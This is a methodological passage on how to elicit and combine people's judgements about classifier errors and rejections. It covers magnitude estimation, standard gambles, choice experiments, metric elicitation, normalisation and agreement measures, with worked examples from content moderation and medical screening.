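Magnitude estimation gives ratio data only if people can make ratio judgements. Psychologists can test this without knowing the true strength of a sensation. One condition, called commutativity, is that the order of two adjustments doesn't matter. If a person makes a light seem twice as bright and then three times as bright as that, the result should match what they get by tripling first and doubling second. If the results differ, the words "twice" and "three times" don't work like numbers for that person. Narens (2006) describes how he and R. Duncan Luce developed theories that state such assumptions and, with colleagues, tested the most important ones.

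Jon Sprouse adapted these techniques to sentences in 2011. Schütze and Sprouse summarise the result as showing that participants could not make ratio comparisons of the acceptability of two sentences. Participants may have treated magnitude estimation as a Likert task with an open-ended set of numbers. One possible reason is that acceptability has no meaningful zero, since it is hard to say what a sentence with no acceptability would be like.

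This is strong evidence against treating magnitude estimates of sentences as ratio data, but it may not fully apply to the SocialNet survey. Being neutral about a decision is a more natural zero than having no acceptability, so people might find it easier to say that they disagree twice as much with one decision as with another. But a clear zero does not guarantee that they can. Lammerts and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that magnitude estimates have ratio properties, and the warm-up tests people's ability to judge ratios only for lines.

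People also use less of the unlimited scale than the method assumes. Schütze and Sprouse report that respondents repeat a small set of numbers, usually whole numbers and often multiples of five or ten. The scale works more like a short list of options that each respondent has made up.

In *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*, Weskott and Fanselow ran three experiments to test the claim that magnitude estimation gives linguists more information than yes-or-no answers or a seven-point scale. They found the three methods largely equivalent, though magnitude estimation was more likely to produce spurious variation under some circumstances. Their experiments compared types of sentence, where a researcher mainly wants to know whether a difference exists. A threshold depends on the sizes of the differences, so their results don't show that a seven-point scale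 would give the right threshold.

A threshold needs only interval data, but people who can't judge ratios may not produce equal intervals either. Narens also examines the psychologist Warren Torgerson's conjecture that people perceive only one relation between two sensations, whether a researcher asks for a ratio or a difference. If they perceive a difference and have to express it as a ratio, they might double their number for every equal step.

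A participant's disagreement with an error might be five equal steps from neutral, their disagreement with a rejection two steps, and their agreement with a correct decision three. On a scale with equal intervals, the values are −5, −2 and 3, and the threshold is 3/8, or about 0.38. If the participant instead starts at 10 and doubles the number for each further step, the values are −160, −20 and 40, and the threshold is 140/200 = 0.7. In this case, asking for ratios would have distorted the interval data that the threshold requires.

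### Slider or open-ended numbers

Roitero, Maddalena and colleagues compared magnitude estimation with a 100-level scale in *On fine-grained relevance scales* (2018), again for judging the relevance of documents. Lammerts reports that they found the two positively correlated, but found the 100-level scale easier to understand. It also did not require normalisation and gave respondents more flexibility than a Likert scale. Raters agreed with each other more when they used the 100-level scale than when they used magnitude estimation.

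Lammerts cites these advantages to explain why the SocialNet survey used the slider as its second scale. The slider stayed second because the survey supposedly needed ratio data. Without that requirement, the main argument for magnitude estimation is that it has no upper limit. This matters for hate speech, where the worst posts may be many times worse than the mild ones. It may matter less for document relevance, because a document can hardly be more than completely relevant. The comparison by Roitero and colleagues may therefore favour the slider more than a comparison on hate speech would.

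A slider with example posts at both ends still looks like the better starting point. Respondents find it easier, and researchers can see when ratings pile up at 100. It is harder to spot a participant who doubles a number for every equal step. The high correlation between the two scales in the SocialNet survey is not enough to decide between them, because two scales can put the posts in almost the same order and still give different distances between them.

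## Asking people to choose between outcomes instead of rating them

A person may not know whether to rate a decision at 40 or 60 but still know whether they would rather trust a machine or wait for a clerk. With choice methods, survey designers ask only for these preferences and calculate the values from the answers. Researchers have used these methods mostly in medicine, where they have compared false alarms with missed disease.

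### The standard gamble

The standard gamble is a choice between a certain outcome and a risky one. YHEC's *Standard gamble* (2016), a glossary entry from a health economics consultancy, describes the usual medical version. A person chooses between living a given number of years in a particular state of health and taking a gamble that leads either to the same number of years in full health or to immediate death. The interviewer changes the probability of death until the person finds the two options equally good.

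The method follows the expected utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944), in which a gamble's value is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The rejection threshold comes from the same sum.

In the sorting office, the certain option is the clerk and the gamble is the machine. An interviewer might tell a customer that a clerk will read her letter correctly but a day later, while the machine will read it now and may send it to the wrong town. She accepts the machine if it has a 95% chance of being right and refuses it at 80%. She accepts it again at 90%, refuses at 85%, and can't decide at 88%. For her, the two options then have the same value:

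0.88·V_c + 0.12·V_w = V_r

This equation defines the threshold, so τ is 0.88. The interviewer doesn't have to know any of the three values. Anyone who wants the ratio k can calculate it from τ as 0.88 / 0.12, or about 7.3.

For content moderation, an interviewer would need one gamble for flagging posts and another for allowing them. The flagging question could be: "There is a 90% chance that this post is hateful. Should SocialNet rank it lower now, or leave it up until a moderator checks it?" Respondents judge both options by weighing the chance that the post is hateful against the chance that it is harmless, so the answer gives the threshold for flagging without a separate value for rejection. The question about allowing posts would also have to mention the moderators' workload, because readers otherwise gain nothing when SocialNet skips the check.

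However, the answers depend on how the interviewer asks. Brazier compared two variants of the standard gamble that should have given the same values for states of health. The values differed significantly, the order of the questions also had an effect, and the respondents' explanations suggested that the method had influenced them. *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities* (Dolan, Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) compared the standard gamble with a method in which both options carry a risk. The two methods should agree if people follow expected utility theory, but their results differed.

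One possible reason is that people don't take probabilities at face value. Suppose a customer's values imply a threshold of 0.8, but she reacts to any small chance of error as if it were twice as large. A 10% chance then feels like 20%, so she is indifferent at 0.9 and her k appears to be 9 instead of 4.

In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe propose comparing two gambles with the same probabilities, so that any distortion affects both equally. The respondent adjusts an outcome instead of a probability. This takes a few more questions, and it works only for outcomes that vary in amount, such as days of delay.

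### Discrete choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in several features, called attributes. The possible values of each attribute are called levels. For the postcode machine, the attributes might be the share of letters it misdirects (2%, 4% or 6%), the share it passes to a clerk (5%, 10% or 20%) and the delay for those letters (5, 10 or 20 hours). These levels make 27 possible machines and 351 pairs of machines. That is too many questions to ask one person, so researchers use a statistical design to pick a small set of pairs that still lets them separate the effects of the attributes.

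They then fit a logit model to the choices. In its simplest form, each attribute has a weight, and the utility U of a machine is the sum of its levels multiplied by their weights. The probability that someone chooses machine A over machine B is

1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

The probability of choosing A is 50% when the two utilities are equal, and it rises as A's utility increases relative to B's. The software searches for the weights that make people's choices most probable.

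Suppose the weights are −0.25 for each percentage point of misdirected letters, −0.05 for each percentage point of letters passed to the clerk and −0.02 for each hour of delay.

| Attribute | Machine A | Contribution | Machine B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirected letters | 2% | −0.50 | 6% | −1.50 |
| Letters passed to the clerk | 20% | −1.00 | 10% | −0.50 |
| Delay for those letters | 10 hours | −0.20 | 5 hours | −0.10 |
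| Utility | | −1.70 | | −2.10 |

A is better by 0.40, so the model predicts that about 60% of people would choose it.

Dividing one weight by another shows how much of one outcome people would trade for the other. Here −0.25 / −0.05 = 5, so people would accept a five-point rise in letters passed to the clerk to avoid a one-point rise in misdirected letters. Dividing also cancels out the weights' arbitrary scale, which shrinks when respondents choose less consistently.

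This 5 equals 1 + k, not k, so k is 4 and the threshold is 0.8, the same as in the original postcode example. If the machine misdirects one more letter in every hundred and passes on the same number, it must also read one fewer correctly. The first weight therefore reflects the difference in value between a correct answer and an error, V_c − V_w. The second reflects the difference between a correct answer and a rejection, V_c − V_r. With V_r at zero, the ratio of the first weight to the second is (V_c − V_w) / V_c, which equals 1 + k.

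The simple model also treats delay as equally bad however many letters it affects. Ten more hours should matter less when the clerk gets 5% of the letters than when the clerk gets 20%. A researcher who wants the threshold to reflect the length of the delay would have to add a term that multiplies the delay by the share of letters the clerk gets.

### False alarms and missed cancers

The best-known figures on this kind of trade-off come from a survey that asked for them directly. For *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000) posted a questionnaire to 800 women in the United States and analysed the answers of 479 who had no history of breast cancer. They asked how many false positives would be acceptable for each life that screening saves. Sixty-three percent of the women would accept 500 or more, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more.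 The researchers estimated the actual number at between 30 and 200.

Setting a threshold requires knowing how many false positives people would accept per cancer found, rather than per life saved. The two ratios differ because many women whose cancer a mammogram finds would have survived without the mammogram or will die despite it. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, cite the mammography result as 500 false positives per missed cancer, but the women judged false positives per life saved.

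Boone and colleagues studied CT colonography, a scan used to screen for bowel cancer. They analysed the choices of 72 patients and 50 healthcare professionals between a standard scan and a hypothetical "enhanced" one. The standard scan found 85% of cancers and correctly cleared 95% of healthy people. The enhanced scan found 95% of cancers, which meant one more cancer found among 5,000 people, but the share of healthy people it cleared fell with each question, down to 10%. The researchers looked for when each participant switched back to the standard scan. Although they call this a discrete choice experiment, only one attribute of the enhanced scan changed, so it works much like a standard gamble.

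A second set of questions was about polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. The table gives the median number of extra false positives that participants would accept for each extra case found.

| Group | Per extra cancer | Per extra polyp |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,250 | 22 |
| Professionals | 1,250 | 6 |
| Both, weighted equally | 2,250 | 6 |

The polyp figures seem slightly too high. They match a calculation that applies the extra false positives to all 5,000 people, although a quarter of them have polyps and so can't get a false positive. Leaving those people out lowers the patients' figure from 22 to 16.5.

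A person with a positive scan goes on to a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel directly. A positive scan is therefore like a rejection, and the serious error is wrongly calling someone healthy. With k at 2,250, the scan should clear someone only if they have at least a 99.96% chance of being free of cancer. For polyps, with k at 6, the threshold is 86%. The average person in the survey's scenario has a 99.8% chance of being free of cancer before any test. By the cancer threshold, everyone should have a colonoscopy unless the scan lowers their risk by more than three quarters.

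The cancer figures for patients are also uncertain because 27 of the 72 preferred the enhanced scan however many false positives it caused. The median patient accepted the highest number offered, so the figure of 4,250 reflects the survey's upper limit as much as patients' preferences.

The range of questions matters in other surveys too. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a European choice experiment with 1,018 women, in which more than 60% would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer, or only about seven false positives per cancer detected. This is consistent with the much larger numbers, because accepting an offer shows only that a person's limit is at least that high.

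### Choice experiments on diagnostic AI

Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, surveyed 802 Australians of screening age. Two specialists currently read each mammogram in Australia. Respondents chose between pairs of screening programmes with six attributes: the role of AI, its accuracy, who owns it, how well its training data represent women, privacy, and the waiting time for results. The researchers divided 32 questions into four sets of eight and gave each person one set, adding a repeated question and a question in which one option was clearly better.

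Replacing one specialist with AI had a weight of −0.300, compared with having two specialists who can both see the AI's results. Each day of waiting had a weight of −0.030, so people disliked the replacement as much as waiting ten more days. AI that decides which mammograms specialists look at had a weight of −0.628, equivalent to waiting 21 more days.

Pearce and colleagues conclude that women would accept this second arrangement if their results came 21 days sooner, which is impossible because the current wait is two weeks. The survey only offered waits of 2 to 14 days, and the calculation assumes that each day is worth the same far outside that range. The ten-day figure is at least possible, since it would mean getting results in four days.

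The average also combines people with very different views, so a single rate of exchange between AI and waiting time does not describe any one group well. The researchers fitted a model that sorts respondents into groups with similar preferences. One group, 40% of the sample, cared most about accuracy and had no strong views on how a programme uses AI. Another 42% were strongly against AI, and the remaining 18% had concerns about it.

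No one could set a threshold from this survey, because it expressed accuracy as the percentage of radiologists the AI outperforms. An AI could outperform most radiologists by missing fewer cancers or by raising fewer false alarms. *Preferences for multi-cancer tests (MCTs) in primary care* reports choice experiments in England about tests that look for several cancers at once. These experiments come closer to providing the information needed to set a threshold, because they have separate attributes for wrong positive results, wrong negative results and waiting time.

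*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments on AI in health care. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, was the most important attribute in 17 of the 30 applications it counted. Such rankings depend on the levels the researchers chose for each attribute. In one experiment, diagnostic accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%, while the time to a diagnosis ranged only from 0 to 30 minutes, so time had little chance to affect anyone's choice. The ratio of the weight for one percentage point of accuracy to the weight for one minute is less sensitive to the chosen levels, as long as each additional point matters as much as the last, and so does each additional minute.

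### Comparing whole classifiers

Metric elicitation uses people's choices between whole classifiers to infer how bad they consider each kind of error. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, developed it for someone such as a doctor who can't put a number on how bad each error is but can say which of two classifiers she would rather use. She sees each classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how many true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives it produces.

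The classifiers all come from one model that estimates the probability of disease. A low threshold for reporting disease causes more false alarms, and a high one causes more missed cases. If the doctor's values add up case by case, her satisfaction rises to a single peak as the threshold increases and then falls. The search for that peak works as follows:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and create classifiers with thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
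2. Ask the doctor to compare neighbouring classifiers, 0 with 0.25, 0.25 with 0.5, and so on.
3. Keep the half of the interval that must contain the peak. If she prefers 0.25 to both 0 and 0.5, keep the part from 0 to 0.5.
4. Divide that part into quarters and repeat until it is small enough.

The threshold at the peak shows how bad one error is relative to the other. If it is 0.125, a missed case is 0.875 / 0.125 = 7 times as bad as a false alarm. Each round halves the interval, so five rounds bring it below 0.05. A later thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), reduces the number of comparisons per round from four to at most three, so the doctor would answer no more than 15 questions.

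Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method could need substantially fewer comparisons than theirs as the target interval shrinks. They also show that the result stays close to the truth if the doctor answers wrongly only when two classifiers are almost equally good to her. But their experiments used simulated respondents whose values they had set in advance.

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first test with people. Ten participants aged 25 to 28 compared pairs of systems for diagnosing breast cancer. For each pair, they saw flow charts and bar charts of the outcomes for 100 patients and clicked on the system they preferred. The thresholds for reporting cancer ranged from 0.031, where a missed cancer was about 31 times as bad as a false alarm, to 0.359, where it was less than twice as bad.

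Each participant then made 15 more comparisons between random pairs. The inferred costs predicted at least 13 of the 15 choices for nine participants and 11 for the tenth. This is encouraging, but the researchers had no baseline to compare it with. If many of the random pairs included an obviously worse system, almost any sensible costs would have predicted the choices.

The interviews afterwards give a better reason to use comparisons. All ten participants knew that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They also found comparing two systems easier than putting a number on how bad each outcome would be.

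These ratios are far below the 2,250 for bowel cancer. The diseases and follow-up tests differ, and so does the range of ratios each method can produce. A search that ends with an interval of 1/32 can't give a threshold below 1/64, so the highest possible ratio is 63, even for someone who thinks a missed cancer is thousands of times worse than a false alarm.

Neither test of the method included rejections, but the same kind of comparison can set a rejection threshold. Suppose one setting of the postcode machine reads 900 of 1,000 letters correctly, misreads 40 and passes 60 to the clerk. A stricter setting reads 850 correctly, misreads 15 and passes on 135. Someone who prefers the stricter setting gives up 50 correct readings to avoid 25 errors, so for this person k must be more than 2 and the threshold above 0.67. A few more comparisons would narrow the range for both.

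### Small probabilities and hypothetical stakes

Many thresholds depend on rare events, which people find hard to judge. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises k from 99 to 999, though the two percentages look almost the same. In the English survey on multi-cancer tests, GPs saw percentages, while members of the public saw descriptions such as "Almost never (1 out of 1000 times)" for a wrong negative result. Counts like this are easier to picture, but the words "almost never" also suggest how worried the respondent should be.

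In the colonoscopy survey, it is hard to tell a firm preference from a misunderstanding. Boone and colleagues told participants that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At that rate, doing 2,250 unnecessary colonoscopies to find one extra cancer would cause four or five perforations. Some participants may have accepted this knowingly, while others may have stopped thinking about the numbers when they saw the word "cancer". When the researchers showed extra slides about the harms to the 47 people who had refused to make a trade-off in the cancer questions, 16 changed their minds.

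Respondents also don't have to live with their choices. In Zhang and colleagues' review, all the experiments used hypothetical scenarios, and none compared people's answers with what they did in practice. Schwartz and colleagues' mammography survey included 76 women who had had a false positive. Of these women, 39% would accept 10,000 or more false positives per life saved, about the same as in the whole sample. So inexperience with false positives does not seem to explain the high numbers, although the group was small.

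Long or complicated questions also cause mistakes. In the pilot for the colonoscopy survey, participants were confused when asked to consider cancer and polyps together, so the researchers separated the two. Three patients couldn't complete the final version even with an interviewer. When Pearce and colleagues repeated a question, 26% of respondents gave a different answer. Researchers often respond by cutting attributes. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* describes cutting 13 possible attributes to four, partly because respondents might have ignored some of a longer list.

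### Compared with ratings

| Method | Respondent's task | What it requires | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Give each outcome a number | Equal steps on the scale and a rating for rejection | Values for each outcome |
| Standard gamble | Find the chance of success that makes the machine as good as a person | An understanding of probabilities | A threshold for each respondent |
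| Discrete choice experiment | Choose between systems with several attributes | Many respondents and a statistical model | Rates of exchange, usually for a group |
| Metric elicitation | Choose between tables of results | A working model and cases with known answers | A ratio of costs for each respondent |

Ratings are the easiest to collect for many individual cases, such as the 40 posts in the SocialNet survey. The standard gamble would take several questions to find a separate threshold for each post, or a few hundred questions in all.

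Unlike an agreement rating, a gamble makes respondents consider what they would give up to get a decision without a moderator. Each respondent also gives a single probability, so agreement and disagreement can't end up in different units.

A platform could use ratings to sort posts into a few groups by severity, then ask respondents a standard gamble question about each group, giving the chances as counts out of 100 or 1,000. Respondents might let the system allow a possible insult at 90% confidence that the post is harmless, but want a moderator to check a possible threat if that confidence is below 99%.

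## Normalising and combining the answers

A standard gamble gives each respondent's threshold directly, on the same 0-to-1 scale for everyone. Open-ended ratings are harder to combine because each respondent picks their own unit. Researchers first have to normalise the ratings, rescaling each person's numbers to make them comparable with other people's. They then have to reduce the results to one value per outcome, and both steps can change the threshold.

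### Why raw numbers can't be averaged

Lammerts gives the example of one person who rates three things 1, 2 and 10 and another who rates them 100, 200 and 1,000. The ratios between the ratings are the same, so the two may hold the same opinions. But in a plain average, the second person contributes 99% of every result.

Real answers can be much further apart. In *Magnitudes of Relevance*, Scholer, Maddalena and colleagues (2014) asked online workers to rate how relevant documents were to a search topic. Workers who could use any positive number gave ratings from 0.01 to 11 million, with a median of 4. The researchers removed unreliable participants, leaving 756 ratings from this group and a second group who had to stay below 100. The largest rating alone would add more than 14,000 to the average, even across all 756 ratings.

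### Geometric averaging

The usual remedy uses the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. Researchers divide each rating by the geometric mean of that person's ratings, then multiply it by the geometric mean of everyone's ratings. Scholer and colleagues do this with logarithms:

log(new rating) = log(old rating) − μ_j + μ

Here μ_j is the average logarithm of person j's ratings, and μ is the average over all the ratings.

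In Lammerts's example, the geometric mean is about 2.7 for the first person, 271 for the second and 27 overall. Normalising therefore multiplies the first person's ratings by 10 and divides the second person's by 10, so both sets become 10, 20 and 100. Scaling all of a person's ratings by the same factor preserves the ratios between them.

Geometric averaging works only for positive numbers. A single zero makes the product zero, so the next step would divide by zero, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Maddalena and colleagues told the participants in their study of document relevance not to use zero or negative numbers. In the SocialNet survey, however, a neutral answer counted as zero and disagreement as negative, so Lammerts rejected geometric averaging.

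Participants typed only positive numbers and the researchers added the minus signs afterwards, so the researchers could have avoided the problem by normalising the positive numbers first, leaving the neutral answers at zero, and then adding the signs. This would have kept each person's ratios but given very small ratings too much influence. If someone's ratings are 10, 50 and 5, changing the 5 to 0.05 makes the other two normalised ratings 4.6 times as large relative to other people's, even though the person has only gone from mild disagreement to almost none.

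### Dividing by the largest rating

Lammerts and colleagues instead divided each participant's ratings by that participant's "maximum estimate" and multiplied the results by 100. They say this puts every rating between −100 and 100 while keeping the ratios.

The normalised ratings are certain to fall between −100 and 100 only if "maximum" means the largest absolute value. Suppose a respondent rates a correct decision 10, an error −50 and a rejection −5. Dividing by the highest rating, 10, and multiplying by 100 gives 100, −500 and −50. Dividing by the largest absolute value, 50, instead gives 20, −100 and −10. The researchers probably used the absolute value, since participants typed positive numbers and the published plots run from −100 to 100.

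With this method, one extreme answer shrinks all of a person's other ratings. Suppose a participant rates 20 decisions at 10 and the other 20 at −10. Normalisation turns these into 100 and −100. If the participant instead gives −1,000 to a decision that left up a violent post, that rating becomes −100 and the other 39 shrink to 1 or −1. The participant feels the same about those 39 decisions, but the ratings now look almost neutral beside other people's.

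This helps explain why the survey's open-ended ratings ended up much closer to zero than its slider ratings:

| Outcome | Open-ended scale | Slider | Open-ended ÷ slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 18.15 | 77.00 | 0.24 |
| True negative | 36.32 | 86.31 | 0.42 |
| False positive | −16.69 | −51.00 | 0.33 |
| False negative | −28.08 | −62.43 | 0.45 |
| Rejection | −4.82 | −16.37 | 0.29 |

Lammerts and colleagues attribute the low numbers to normalisation. The last column ranges from 0.24 to 0.45, so the two scales also give the values different relative sizes. If all five values had shrunk by the same factor, the threshold would not have changed. The true and false negatives shrank the least. They include the four posts that drew the strongest reactions, which fits the explanation, because normalisation keeps a person's most extreme ratings near 100 and shrinks the rest. The slider's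 upper limit may also have contributed by capping the strongest ratings on that scale.

The researchers did not normalise the slider ratings, which also involves an assumption, that differences in the ratings reflect differences in opinion. A participant who never goes above 60 may have weaker opinions than one who often chooses 100, or may just be more cautious with the slider.

### The median, then the mean

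After normalising the ratings, the researchers took the median rating for each of the 40 scenarios. They then averaged the eight medians for each outcome. For true positives, for example:

V_TP = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₈) / 8

where m₁ is the median rating of the first true positive, and so on. They chose medians because the ratings were skewed, and Lammerts also reports many extreme outliers.

A median can hide the ratings of a large minority. If 35 of 68 participants rate a decision at 5 and the other 33 rate it at −100, the median is 5, while the mean is −46. The median would still be 5 if the 33 had rated it at −1.

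This also removes much of the advantage of an open-ended scale. Dividing by the largest rating caps everyone's answers at 100, and the median then does not depend on how far the other ratings lie from it.

Averaging the eight medians hides differences between posts. For example, participants were generally neutral about one of the eight false negatives, the call for a border wall. If the median for that post was zero, the other seven averaged about −32, compared with the published average of −28 for all eight. The average also gives each post the same weight. On a real platform, mild insults may be much more common than threats among the posts the system misses, so the average missed post may do less harm than the survey's value implies.

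### One pair of respondents, three thresholds

Even without medians, the method of combining ratings affects the result. Suppose respondent A gives the ratings in the example above, and respondent B uses larger numbers:

| | Correct | Wrong | Rejected | Threshold (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −50 | −5 | 0.75 |
| B | 100 | −100 | −10 | 0.45 |
| Average of the raw ratings | 55 | −75 | −7.5 | 0.52 |
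| A, normalised | 20 | −100 | −10 | 0.75 |
| B, normalised | 100 | −100 | −10 | 0.45 |
| Average of the normalised ratings | 60 | −100 | −10 | 0.56 |

Normalisation leaves both individual thresholds unchanged but raises the group's threshold from 0.52 to 0.56. Averaging the two individual thresholds instead gives a group threshold of 0.60.

The results differ because each method gives A and B different weights. Write d for the distance between a person's ratings of a correct answer and an error, V_c − V_w. Since τ = (V_r − V_w) / d, the distance between that person's ratings of a rejection and an error is d × τ. The threshold from the averaged ratings is therefore

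τ_group = (d_A·τ_A + d_B·τ_B) / (d_A + d_B)

This is a weighted average of the two thresholds, with d as the weight. In the raw ratings, d is 60 for A and 200 for B, so B has 77% of the weight. Normalisation raises d to 120 for A and leaves it at 200 for B, which reduces B's share to 62.5%. An unweighted average of the thresholds gives A and B equal weight.

So dividing by the largest rating does not give people equal weight. Someone who rates a correct answer at 100 and an error at −100 has a d of 200. Someone who rates them at 1 and −100 has a d of 101 and counts about half as much. Averaging ratings normalised in this way therefore gives less weight to people who think an error is much worse than a correct answer is good, and these people tend to want the highest thresholds.

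### How much each person should count

B may use larger numbers than A because B cares more about what the system does, or simply because B likes large numbers. There is a case for giving B more weight if B cares more, but otherwise the extra weight is a mistake. We can't tell which is true from the ratings, since they are the same either way.

Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility: A Comment* (1938), Lionel Robbins tells of a Brahmin who rejects utilitarianism because he believes he is ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this view but thought science could not refute it. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but as an ethical assumption rather than a scientific finding.

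John Harsanyi was more optimistic. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he assumed that individual and social preferences both follow expected utility theory, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. He proved that the social value of an option is then a weighted sum of its values to individuals. This supports adding up people's values but doesn't determine the weights. He thought people compare utilities all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes.

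A survey designer can't easily do that for 68 strangers. Any rule for rescaling their answers includes a decision about how much each person counts, even if it is meant only to remove differences in how people use numbers.

Some differences should also remain after normalisation. Maddalena and colleagues found that people differed in how they perceived relative differences in relevance, and doubted that a single view could represent all users. Such differences appear in the ratios between a person's ratings, which stay the same when that person's unit changes. A and B, for example, still want thresholds of 0.75 and 0.45 whatever units they use.

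### Alternatives

The equal-range method rescales each person's ratings so that an error and a correct answer are equally far apart for everyone. If an error is set at 0 and a correct answer at 1, a person's rating of a rejection is their threshold. A's threshold is then 0.75 and B's is 0.45, so the average is 0.60. Averaging individual thresholds therefore also compares people, because it assumes that getting a correct answer instead of an error matters equally to everyone.

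Researchers could instead set the range from each person's lowest single rating to their highest. In a survey with 40 scenarios, this would bring back the problem of extreme answers.

The equal-variance method rescales everyone's ratings to have the same variance, a measure of spread that uses all of a person's answers. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend it in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020) as a way to give everyone an equal say. Extreme answers still matter, but less. In the earlier example, a single rating of −1,000 shrinks the other 39 by a factor of about 16 instead of 100. However, the variance depends on which scenarios are chosen. Adding posts about immigration would increase the variance for people with strong views on immigration and so reduce the weight of their other opinions.

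Another option is to calculate each person's threshold and take the median. This ignores how strongly people feel and uses only the order of their thresholds. A calibrated system serves each person best at their own threshold and less well the further it moves from that threshold, so no other threshold could win a majority vote against the median.

| Method | What it assumes | τ for A and B |
|---|---|---|
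| Raw ratings | The same number means the same strength of feeling for everyone | 0.52 |
| Division by the largest absolute rating | Everyone's strongest reaction is equally strong | 0.56 |
| Equal range from error to correct answer | A correct answer instead of an error matters equally to everyone | 0.60 |
| Equal variance | The overall spread of feeling is the same for everyone | 0.60 |
| Median threshold | Each person counts once, however strongly they feel | 0.60 |

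The last three methods agree here partly because there are only two respondents. If a third respondent had a threshold of 0.99, the average threshold would be 0.73 and the median would be 0.75.

With an odd number of respondents, the median also gives the same result whether researchers work with thresholds or with k, because the person with the median k also has the median threshold. Here k is the cost of an error divided by the benefit of a correct answer, both measured from the respondent's rating of a rejection. The average can give different results. k is 3 for A and about 0.82 for B, and their average of 1.91 corresponds to a threshold of 0.66, whereas averaging the two thresholds gives 0.60.

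The median is also less sensitive to odd answers. Someone who rates a correct answer at 50, an error at −10 and a rejection at −40 has a calculated threshold of −0.5, which means the system should never reject. A few such results could noticeably distort an average, but the median would be the same however low they were. Researchers would still have to exclude or question anyone who rated errors above correct answers, because the formula doesn't work for their ratings.

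For the SocialNet survey, the median threshold looks like the best choice, and it would have taken little extra work. Lammerts had already averaged each participant's ratings for each outcome to compare demographic groups. Those averages are enough to calculate two thresholds for every participant, one for flagging posts and one for allowing them. The individual thresholds would be rough, because each average comes from only eight ratings, and they would still depend on which posts the researchers assigned to each outcome. But they would show how much people differ. A single setting would suit participants fairly well if most wanted a threshold near 0.7, but if half wanted 0.4 and half wanted 0.95, any threshold in between would suit almost nobody.

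## Checking reliability and validity

A survey is reliable if repeating it would give much the same results, and valid if it measures what the researchers want to know. Lammerts and colleagues checked reliability by calculating how closely the SocialNet participants agreed with each other, and validity by comparing the open-ended ratings with the slider ratings. They concluded that magnitude estimation passed both checks, but a survey can pass both and still give the wrong threshold.

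### Krippendorff's alpha

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same item. D_e is the expected disagreement, the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data, regardless of item. If people agree on the rating of every item, D_o is 0 and alpha is 1. Alpha is 0 if two ratings of the same item differ as much, on average, as two ratings picked at random, and negative if they differ more.

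Squared differences suit interval data. Krippendorff (2021), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, explains that alpha also works for other levels of measurement, for any number of raters, and when answers are missing.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben rate four decisions by a moderation system:

| Decision | Ana | Ben | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct decision | 20 | 60 | 1,600 |
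| Second correct decision | 60 | 20 | 1,600 |
| First error | −20 | −60 | 1,600 |
| Second error | −60 | −20 | 1,600 |

D_o is 1,600. The eight ratings form 28 pairs, and their average squared difference, D_e, is about 4,571. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1,600 / 4,571 = 0.65.

For the two correct decisions alone, D_o is still 1,600. But the four ratings are all positive and closer together, so D_e is only 1,067 and alpha is −0.5. Ana and Ben disagree about which correct decision deserves the higher rating. Their overall alpha is still 0.65 because they agree that correct decisions are good and errors are bad.

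### Agreement in the SocialNet survey

Lammerts and colleagues report alpha for each outcome and for all 40 decisions together:

| Outcome | Open-ended scale | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| True negative | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| False positive | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| False negative | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Rejection | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| All decisions | 0.78 | 0.44 |

Lammerts requires 0.8 for reliable conclusions and 0.6 for tentative ones. The open-ended scale's 0.78 therefore supports only tentative conclusions, although he calls its results reliable. The slider's 0.44 is too low for either.

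He had expected the slider to do better, as it had in Roitero and colleagues' study of document relevance. The researchers take the opposite result as a sign that magnitude estimation suits the task. However, they normalised only the open-ended ratings. Normalisation removes some of the differences in how people use numbers, so it may explain part of the open-ended scale's advantage. Dividing each slider user's ratings by their largest one would have made the comparison fairer.

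On both scales, alpha is much higher for all the decisions together than for most of the separate outcomes. Lammerts gives much the same explanation as the example above. People mostly rate correct decisions positively and errors and rejections negatively, but their ratings within an outcome look more random.

Agreement on the sign of a rating is not enough to set a threshold. Suppose one person rates a correct decision at 75 and an error at −25, another rates them at 25 and −75, and both rate a rejection at 0. Their alpha for the three ratings is 0.67, which is above the cut-off for tentative conclusions, but the first person's ratings imply a threshold of 0.25 and the second's imply 0.75.

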